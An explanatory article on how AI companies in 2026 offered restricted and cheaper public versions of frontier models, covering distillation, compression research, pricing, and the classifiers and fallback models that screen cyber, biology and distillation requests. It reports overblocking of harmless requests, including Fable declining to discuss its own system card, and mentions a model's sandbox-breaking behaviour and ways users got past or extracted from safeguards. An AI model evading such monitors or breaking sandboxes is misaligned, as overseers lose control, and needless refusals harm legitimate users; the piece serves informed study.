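# Restricted Frontier AI Models and Their Cheaper Public Versions: The Capability Gap

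## What are restricted and cheaper versions of one AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The companies that build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, usually sell more than one at a time. During 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each offered several closely related models at different prices and with different rules about who could use them.

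A model family is a set of models that one company releases under one generation name and that share some or all of their training. A restricted version is available only to approved users, while a public version is available to any customer. The capability gap between two versions is the difference in what they can do on a stated task, with stated safeguards and a stated budget. All three must be stated because the gap can change with each. For example, two versions can be equally good at writing a spreadsheet formula but differ greatly in their ability to break into a server.

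### Weights, tokens and prices

What a model can do depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model tries to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of attempts, a mathematical procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The material for one recent model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, included public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated. A second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results, to teach the company's models to work through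 a problem at length before they reply.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, however many people use the model. Two products with the same weights are therefore the same model, even if their names differ. Any difference in their behaviour could come from the instructions the company supplies, the computing time it allows, or a safety classifier, which is a separate automated check that flags requests, answers or internal activity and can block the model's answer.

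Companies charge for use of their models by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, costs $8 per million input tokens (what the customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (what comes back), according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). A programmer who sends 50,000 tokens of code and gets 10,000 tokens back would pay 80 cents for Fable 5.2 and 20 cents for Sol.

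That calculation assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. Cost per task, the cost of having a model attempt one task, is often more useful. If a model costs twice as much per token but needs only a third as many tokens, each task costs a third less. Anthropic defended the price of Fable 5 on these grounds in June, when it cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, promised customers a lower overall cost per task.

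### System cards and capability thresholds

Much of the public evidence about these models comes from system cards, the documents in which companies report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each release. It runs most of the tests itself, but outside groups such as METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute run some of them. Scores can come from different versions of a model, so readers have to check which version was tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable to measure what the public gets. For some biology tests, it instead used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a copy without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

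System cards also record whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and judges, with some uncertainty, that it has not reached CB-2.

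OpenAI's scale, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model at that level.

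A cheaper model can still reach a company's risk thresholds. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the cheapest. Infobae reported that by November both GPT-6.2 models had reached Critical in cybersecurity, including Sol, which has a quarter of Astra's token price. The thresholds may also be unclear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi agreed that the newest Mythos model does not reach CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its answer.

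### Five relations between versions

In the closest relation, the restricted and public versions are the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, and so do their successors, the 5.1 and 5.2 pairs. Fable, the public version, has classifiers that screen for requests in risky areas of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and others that screen for attempts at distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Mythos, the restricted version, has some of these safeguards lifted, and which ones depends on the user. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it lifted the cyber safeguards for its cyber-defence partners. For biology researchers, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Both arrangements are examples of trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards.

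A smaller sibling, by contrast, is a separate, cheaper model from the same family, with its own weights. GPT-5.6 comprises the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with its previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price. It also matched each model's safeguards to that model's capabilities. Anthropic's models have comparable tiers, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 places that model below the Opus and Mythos classes in capability.

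The same model name can refer to a different rank in each generation. Sol was the top model in GPT-5.6, but in GPT-6 OpenAI put Astra above it and Sol became the cheaper model. Comparisons between Sol and Astra therefore need version numbers to be meaningful.

A company or customer can also cut costs without changing the model's weights by lowering the reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. The price per token stays the same, but the model writes less reasoning, so each task costs less and results on harder tasks tend to be worse. For this reason, OpenAI reports GPT-5.6's results as curves across several effort levels instead of single scores. More thinking does not always help, though. On Vending-Bench, which tests how well a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than maximum effort, according to a correction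 Anthropic made to its system card two days after release. Fable 5.2 also has a separate speed setting, a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

A fourth kind of version is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on material from one field. Neowin described GPT-5.4-Cyber as a variant of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive cybersecurity. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed, and then GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol for work that general models often refuse, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that the model completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's own testing, far more than the ordinary Sol, yet its rating stayed at High. This suggests that much of the improvement came from refusing less, though the rating is too coarse to rule out a gain in skill.

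OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders has two tiers, according to *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, provides Sol itself without its usual system-level safeguards. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The last relation is between a new model and an older one that the company keeps as a backup. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. This is called fallback: a weaker model handles the flagged request instead of the request being refused. In June Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model. By November Anthropic also had Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking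 behavior*. The older model suits this role because it is weaker and can do less with a dangerous request. A customer who has chosen Fable 5.2 may therefore get answers from three different models. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets the user choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

| Relation | Example | Weights | Safeguards | Price per token | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
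| Same weights, different safeguards | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Same | Fewer on Mythos 5 | Same | Mythos 5: vetted users; Fable 5: any customer |
| Smaller sibling | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Different | Fitted to each model | Lower for Terra, lowest for Luna | Any customer, after a restricted preview |
| Lower reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol at low and at high effort | Same | Same | Same, but fewer tokens per task | Same users |
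| Further training for one field | GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's, altered by more training | Fewer refusals, with identity checks and monitoring | Need not change | Vetted defenders |
| Older model as fallback | Claude Opus 4.8 behind Claude Fable 5 | Different | Its own | Half of Fable 5's | Any customer |

### Restricted and expensive are separate properties

Anthropic charges a vetted security team the same rate for Mythos, the restricted model in its main pair, as it charges anyone else for Fable, the public one. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, and the 5.2 versions both cost $8 and $40.

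The other combinations exist too. Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that came before this pair, cost more than twice as much as Mythos 5. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same token prices as Fable 5.2 and is on general sale. Luna was briefly both cheap and restricted. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, OpenAI at first opened the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request.

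A model's price and its restrictions can vary separately because price depends heavily on the cost of running the model, while restriction depends on what a user could do with the answers. The same weights cost about the same to run for any user. A shortage of computing capacity can also lead a developer to limit access, even if it doesn't consider the model dangerous. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to include it in subscription plans for only two weeks, then charge extra for it until there was enough capacity to stop doing so.

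### Releases from April to November 2026

The sequence begins with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

- Early April: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
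- 12 June: Anthropic suspends both after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and later restores them.
- 26 June: OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.
- 30 June: Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller sibling.
- 9 July: OpenAI publishes the system card for the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna.
- 10 August: OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).
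- 1 September: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.
- 3 September: OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers.
- Some weeks later: OpenAI brings out GPT-6.1 Sol at its DevDay event, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.
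- By 10 November: OpenAI has introduced GPT-6 Cyber, to judge from a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.
- 17 November: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a date given in the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*.

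## How is a cheaper version made, and what is lost?

The amount of computation needed to run a language model depends mostly on how many weights it uses. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A dense model with N weights, also called parameters, therefore performs about 2N operations per token, or 140 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters and 16 billion for one with 8 billion. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because correcting the weights takes more work than making a prediction, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. These estimates are approximate, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a longer formula, partly because attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, accounts for a noticeable share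 of the computation in small models that handle long texts.

Memory costs money too. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and the processor has to read them again for each new token. A developer can save money by giving the model fewer weights, using only some of them for each token, storing each one in fewer bits, or having the model write less.

### Training a smaller model, with or without a teacher

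The plainest approach is to train a smaller model from scratch on similar data. The cost of running it falls roughly in proportion to N. Researchers predict how good it will be with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. Busbridge and colleagues use this one:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. More data shrinks the B term but not the A term, so a small model eventually stops catching up with a larger one. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use train small models on far more than that, since they pay for training once but pay to run the model for every answer.

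Distillation gives the small model, known as the student, more to learn from. In ordinary pretraining, the target is the single token that came next in the document. In distillation, it is the whole set of probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to the possible next tokens. A model first gives each possible token a raw score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ beforehand makes the probabilities more even if τ is above 1, which is why they are known as soft targets. If p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) the student's, both at temperature τ, the loss for one position in the text is

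L = −τ² Σ p(a) log q(a)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker corrections that a higher temperature would otherwise produce. A developer can also mix this loss with the ordinary one.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations matter. The teacher gives them scores of 4, 2 and 1, and the student gives them 2, 2 and 1. The probabilities, rounded, are:

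| Next word | Ordinary target | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 100% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| Sydney | 0% | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| Melbourne | 0% | 4% | 14% | 16% |

At τ = 1 the student's loss is 0.90. It would fall to its minimum, 0.52, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. Ordinary training would push the probabilities of both Sydney and Melbourne towards zero. Training on the teacher's probabilities also teaches the student that Sydney is nearly three times as likely a mistake as Melbourne. Researchers call this extra information dark knowledge, though they disagree about whether it explains why distillation works. In a looser form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's text without its probabilities. Outsiders can do this too, by buying answers through a company's ordinary service.

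The student costs less to run than the teacher because it has fewer weights. But it can cost more to train than a model of the same size trained without a teacher, because the teacher has to produce a prediction for every training token. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher helps train an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens, the student's own training takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations, and the teacher's predictions take about 1.4 × 10²³, nearly three times as many.

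To find out when distillation is worthwhile, Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, varying the teacher, the student and the amount of data separately. Their formula predicted a student's loss to within about 1%. A teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which the students got worse, an effect known as the capacity gap.

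In the experiments, ordinary training always matched distillation when given enough data or computing power. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A company that sells a flagship model meets the second condition, so Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to distil, but that is not evidence that they do. The experiments measured next-token prediction on English web text, not coding or long reasoning, where the versions on sale differ most visibly.

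### Compressing a finished model

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT choose those weights by running sample text, known as calibration data, through the model. Zeroing half the weights should halve the 2N operations, but an ordinary processor still multiplies by the zeros. The model runs much faster only if the zeros follow a pattern the hardware can skip, such as two in every four weights. Developers can also remove whole layers, which reduces N. That does more damage, so they usually distil the original model into the smaller one.

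Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the method amounts to rounding. The model still performs 2N operations per token, but it needs less memory and the processor has less data to read. If the developer also rounds the intermediate results (activations), the processor can also perform the operations faster.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, measured both the savings and the damage on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last three columns below give the compressed model's scores as a percentage of the original's.

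| Compression | Tokens per second | Memory in use | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41,498 | 20.4 GB | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wanda pruning, any half of the weights | 42,337 | 20.4 GB | 84 | 40 | 101 |
| Wanda pruning, two in every four weights | 71,194 | 20.4 GB | 61 | 31 | 96 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 41,562 | 10.5 GB | 100 | 81 | 84 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 55,109 | 20.3 GB | 97 | 88 | 102 |
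| Minitron-Depth, half the layers removed, then distillation | 78,606 | 13.7 GB | 92 | 47 | 86 |

Only the distilled model needed fewer operations, 1.03 trillion for a test run of the network instead of 1.92 trillion. It also took by far the most computation to make. Von Rad and colleagues estimate 140 hours of training on a large cluster, while Wanda took 41 seconds. GPTQ barely changed the tokens produced per second, but it halved memory use and cut the delay before an answer from 955 to 730 milliseconds.

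A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by design. Its developer splits much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. The N in 2N then counts only the active parameters. Qwen-3-30B-A3, which von Rad and colleagues also compressed, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it needs about 6 billion operations per token instead of 60 billion. It saves no memory, because the routing network may send the next token to any of the experts. Activating even fewer experts would cut computation further, but von Rad and colleagues tested only pruning and quantization on this model, so their results don't show how much that would reduce quality.

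Lower reasoning effort reduces computation but not memory use. A model that reasons for 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000 performs about a fifth of the operations. A customer can reverse this saving at any time, unlike the others.

### Knowledge, reasoning and the form of the test

The table suggests that compression spares knowledge and damages reasoning. After Wanda removed half its weights, Llama fell from 76.8% to 19.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 30.2% to 7.6% on the harder MATH-500. But part of this contrast may come from the tests, because the knowledge tests were multiple choice. A damaged model only had to rank the options and could score by guessing. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pruned models can often still pick out a correct answer that they no longer produce when asked directly.

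In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) measured the effect of answer format separately from the effect of the task. They damaged eight models using four kinds of random damage and three real compression methods, then tested them on 16 tasks, each in four answer formats. For each combination, they estimated an exponent that describes how fast the score falls as the damage grows. Under compression, the exponent for writing out an answer was 1.4 times as large as for choosing it from a list. The exponent was 2.1 times as large as for choosing from a list when the answer had to be in JSON, a common data format, and 6.5 times as large when it had to be written twice in a fixed template.

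This matters for models that operate other software, because calls to other programs must be formatted exactly right. In Wang and Bagci's tests of such calls, 68% of the errors caused by damage were formatting errors, and 77% of the calls with formatting errors still contained the right function and arguments.

When answers were short, a model's tasks failed in much the same order under compression as under random damage, with a correlation of 0.875 between the two orders (1 would be perfect agreement). Wang and Bagci could therefore use the random damage, plus a short test on four tasks, to predict a compressed model's accuracy on the other twelve. Their predictions were typically off by 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 for a forecast that assumed every ability declines equally. The order did not hold for long answers, where pruning made multi-step reasoning more fragile.

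### Are rare facts the first to go?

Studies disagree about whether compression removes rare knowledge first. Wang and Bagci took questions that the original models answered correctly and counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. Compressed models tended to lose rare answers first, with a correlation between frequency and survival of 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions. Similarly, *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that specialised knowledge of particular roles suffered more than broad academic knowledge. The gap was small under quantization and large under pruning.

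Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, after testing 11 compression methods on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Mild compression reduced accuracy by a similar proportion on well-known and obscure subjects. Heavier compression tended to reduce it by a larger proportion on well-known subjects, though accuracy on them remained higher.

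Wu and colleagues sorted questions by how well known the subject is, while Wang and Bagci sorted them by how common the answer is. The two measures can differ, since a question about an obscure politician can have "France" as its answer. Wang and Bagci tested both explanations on capital cities and found that the frequency of the capital's name predicted whether the answer survived compression (correlations of 0.48 to 0.70), but the frequency of the country's name did not (−0.22 to 0.18). This makes their explanation more convincing, at least for short factual answers. Wu and colleagues also found that compressed models often remained confident when they got wrong what they had previously got right, so a user would have no sign that anything was missing.

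### Long reasoning can eat up the saving

A small rounding error matters more if hundreds of later steps depend on it. How much more depends on the model and on how far the developer reduces its numerical precision. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found no loss with 4-bit weights, or with 8-bit weights and activations, but significant risks at lower precision. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found larger losses in the general-purpose Llama-3 models, which lost 11% of their accuracy on a maths test on average and 32% at worst. A later 2025 paper, also titled *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, found that the smallest models had the largest losses, and that a short round of extra training restored their original performance.

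A model compressed to three bits may also write far more. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), compressing one model to three bits with a method called AWQ cut its score on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and raised its average reasoning length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The weights took up about a fifth of their former space, but the model performed 4.5 times as many operations per problem. With GPTQ, another three-bit method, the model scored 71.6% and averaged 6,800 tokens. The 2025 study of reasoning models had found no increase in length. In both studies, reasoning stayed close to its normal length under mild quantization.

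Calibration data can also change the result. Llama scored 55% on GSM8K when von Rad and colleagues pruned it using maths and science problems, compared with 37% when they used general web text. They suggest that knowledge may survive so well partly because developers have traditionally checked compression on knowledge tests.

It is less clear how these findings apply to frontier models. Von Rad and colleagues found that larger models generally withstood compression better, but *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues that compression hurts more as models grow. The largest model in *UniComp* had 70 billion parameters.

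### Refusals do not follow average scores

A compressed model that still does well on ordinary tasks may have become more or less willing to help with dangerous ones. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.04) between how much of its performance a model kept and how much of its safety score it kept. Removing half the weights with the pruning method Wanda left Llama's safety score intact but cut that of Qwen-2.5-7B, a similar open model, to 77% of the original. Yet Qwen kept more of its knowledge and reasoning than Llama did.

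Safety scores also need careful interpretation, because a model may fail to comply with a harmful request by answering incoherently rather than refusing. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counted refusals and incoherent answers separately in models that also process images. At 50% pruning, models complied with fewer harmful requests largely because more of their answers were incoherent. With 4-bit quantization, one model still refused 34% of harmful requests and answered only 2% incoherently.

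### Removing one skill on purpose

Compression removes abilities that the developer would prefer to keep. A developer might instead want to remove only a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, from the public model. It can use a classifier to filter out training documents that teach the skill. It can also train the model afterwards to avoid using the skill, by penalising useful answers to dangerous questions while still rewarding good answers to ordinary ones. Both methods are difficult because dangerous and ordinary skills overlap. A programmer looking for a security flaw reads code in much the same way as one looking for any other bug.

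It is also hard to tell whether a model has lost a skill or merely refuses more often. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by pruning the weights most closely tied to harmful answers, then disabling the models' ability to refuse. Llama and two versions of the open model OLMo still gave fewer harmful answers than before. In Mistral and a less heavily trained version of OLMo, the improvement did not last, which suggests that the pruning had mainly made them refuse more.

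Anthropic reported an attempt at selective removal when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a week after it announced Project Glasswing. The company wrote that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it did not describe the method or give a result. Anthropic did report that Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was also weaker overall, so this is little evidence that the attempt worked. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi summarised its cyber skill as similar to that of Opus 4.6. Since Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, the attempt may have held its cyber skill back. Confirming this would require a comparison with the same model trained without the attempt, which Anthropic did not include in the announcement.

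Anthropic deliberately avoided training the next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. This is weaker than filtering, because the pretraining data may still contain text about security.

Opus 5 became much better at cyber tasks anyway, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability. In one test, Anthropic turned safeguards off and gave each model 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with five attempts per group to produce a working exploit. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5. In a separate test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many targets as Mythos 5 but completed only 4 exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on simulated company and industrial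 networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5.

Leaving out the cyber tasks therefore did not prevent the model from learning cyber skills. It may have slowed the model's progress in writing exploits in particular, but the gap with Mythos 5 isn't enough evidence of that, because the two models may also differ in size and many other ways.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna as smaller than Sol but gives no sizes. Its system card gives one general account of training for all three and does not state whether any of them was trained using another. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the same publisher, lists the same details as undisclosed for Opus 5.

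Anthropic says in its system card for Opus 5 that the training data included text generated by other models, which is distillation in the loose sense. But it does not name those models, and it says the same of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the statement does not show that Opus in particular was distilled from a specific model. It remains unclear whether Anthropic distilled Opus from a Mythos model, or whether OpenAI distilled the newer Sol models from Astra. Some other developers disclose more about their use of distillation. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemini and Gemma among the model families that have benefited from it.

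Prices can't establish the models' relative sizes. Opus 5 launched at half the token price of Fable 5, which would imply half as many active parameters if prices followed the 2N rule. But prices also depend on hardware, demand and profit margins, and Anthropic has since cut Fable 5's price by a fifth without saying anything about its size.

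## How can the same model be both public and restricted?

Training a dangerous skill out of a model is difficult, partly because ordinary work depends on much of the same skill. Anthropic left such skills in Claude Fable 5's weights and put automated checks around the model. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those checks turned off for vetted users.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why a web server crashes when it receives a certain message. The programmer may be repairing the server or planning to attack it. As the model processes the question, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, that reflect what the text is about. A probe, a small classifier trained on these numbers, checks them for signs of harmful cyber work. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the probe screens all traffic. This should add little computation,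 because the model computes the activations anyway.

If the probe flags the conversation, the system sends it to a second language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cyber exchanges. The system then uses the results from both to decide whether to block. The second model reads only flagged conversations because reading every one would take far more compute. If the conversation passes, Fable 5 answers as usual.

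To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, added variations that imitate jailbreaks, and then kept adding attacks produced by its automated testing systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because those tasks make widespread abuse possible.

The checks continue after the first message. In ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Material the model reads while working can also trigger them. Opus 5 has the same kind of probe and second model, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists memory, files, search results and connected tools among the possible triggers. A programmer who asks a harmless question can therefore be blocked because of something in an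 attached file.

The product determines what the programmer sees after a block, according to the card's section on new safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user which model answered. Developers who build their own software on Claude use the Messages API, which by default blocks the request and returns a refusal that includes the category of the reason. They can then send the request to another model themselves, or opt in to automatic fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and record an event each time.

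The switch can continue after the request that caused it. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks in a command-line environment. If a block occurred during a task, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of it.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It also uses the records to find requests that were blocked by mistake, and has promised not to train new models on them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi listed the retention rule among four good reasons not to use Fable. Since version 5.1, eligible business customers have been able to avoid the rule.

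### What the classifiers cover

The cyber classifiers cover exploit writing and the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between computers inside a network. When Anthropic ran its cyber tests with Fable 5 set to block requests instead of passing them to a fallback model, Fable 5 made no progress, although the tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. With fallback on, its cyber performance is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, so Anthropic did not report separate cyber scores for it. The classifiers also block some legitimate engineering, including the whole category of task in ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form.

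Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of biology questions related to weapons, but Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests at launch. Anthropic said it worried that well-resourced attackers could benefit from help with risky research, and that its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, an ability that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models on this test without any explicit training for the task.

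The subject of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A chemist doing that work today would ask many of the same questions a poisoner might.

Distillation is harder to recognise from a single question because the requests can be about anything. Anthropic has described large-scale attempts, often using thousands of fake accounts, to collect Claude's answers and train competing models on them. When a classifier flags such an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the collector gets training data from a weaker model. Anthropic later added defences that do not depend on fallback. One known way to extract a model's reasoning is to edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping that reasoning.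 Anthropic blocked this for new API accounts from version 5.1 and for all API accounts from 5.2. According to Anthropic figures cited by Help Net Security, distillers collected 90% to 99% less data once the company applied the methods now built into Fable 5.2.

### The safety margin

Every classifier makes mistakes, and its developer can choose which kind it makes more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a company sets its classifier to catch 99% of harmful requests, which also makes it flag 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the classifier catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 20,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A looser setting might flag only 0.5% of harmless requests but catch 90% of harmful ones. About 15,000 fewer harmless requests would be blocked, but ten harmful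 ones would get through instead of one. Any classifier that looks for something rare involves this trade-off.

Anthropic chose to let its cyber classifiers block many harmless requests. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful and requests that could be either defensive or offensive, such as looking for security flaws. They also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this group the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model. The margin limits the harm from a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers, because the requests it lets through were probably harmless anyway.

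Anthropic again expanded the range of requests its classifiers flag before it restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws, which led to the US export controls. Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, but it trained a new classifier to block the technique and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless coding and debugging. Some users then concluded that the model had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that a rerun by the benchmarking group BridgeBench showed that the weights had not changed and that the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

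Fable's safeguards sometimes blocked harmless requests. thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad, and found that Fable would not discuss its own system card. Anthropic defended the broad blocking by saying that a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

### The safeguard that users could not see

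Fable 5 launched with a fourth safeguard, against using it to build other frontier models. It covered work such as assembling pretraining data pipelines, building software that spreads training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The company was also concerned about speeding up AI development in general and about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

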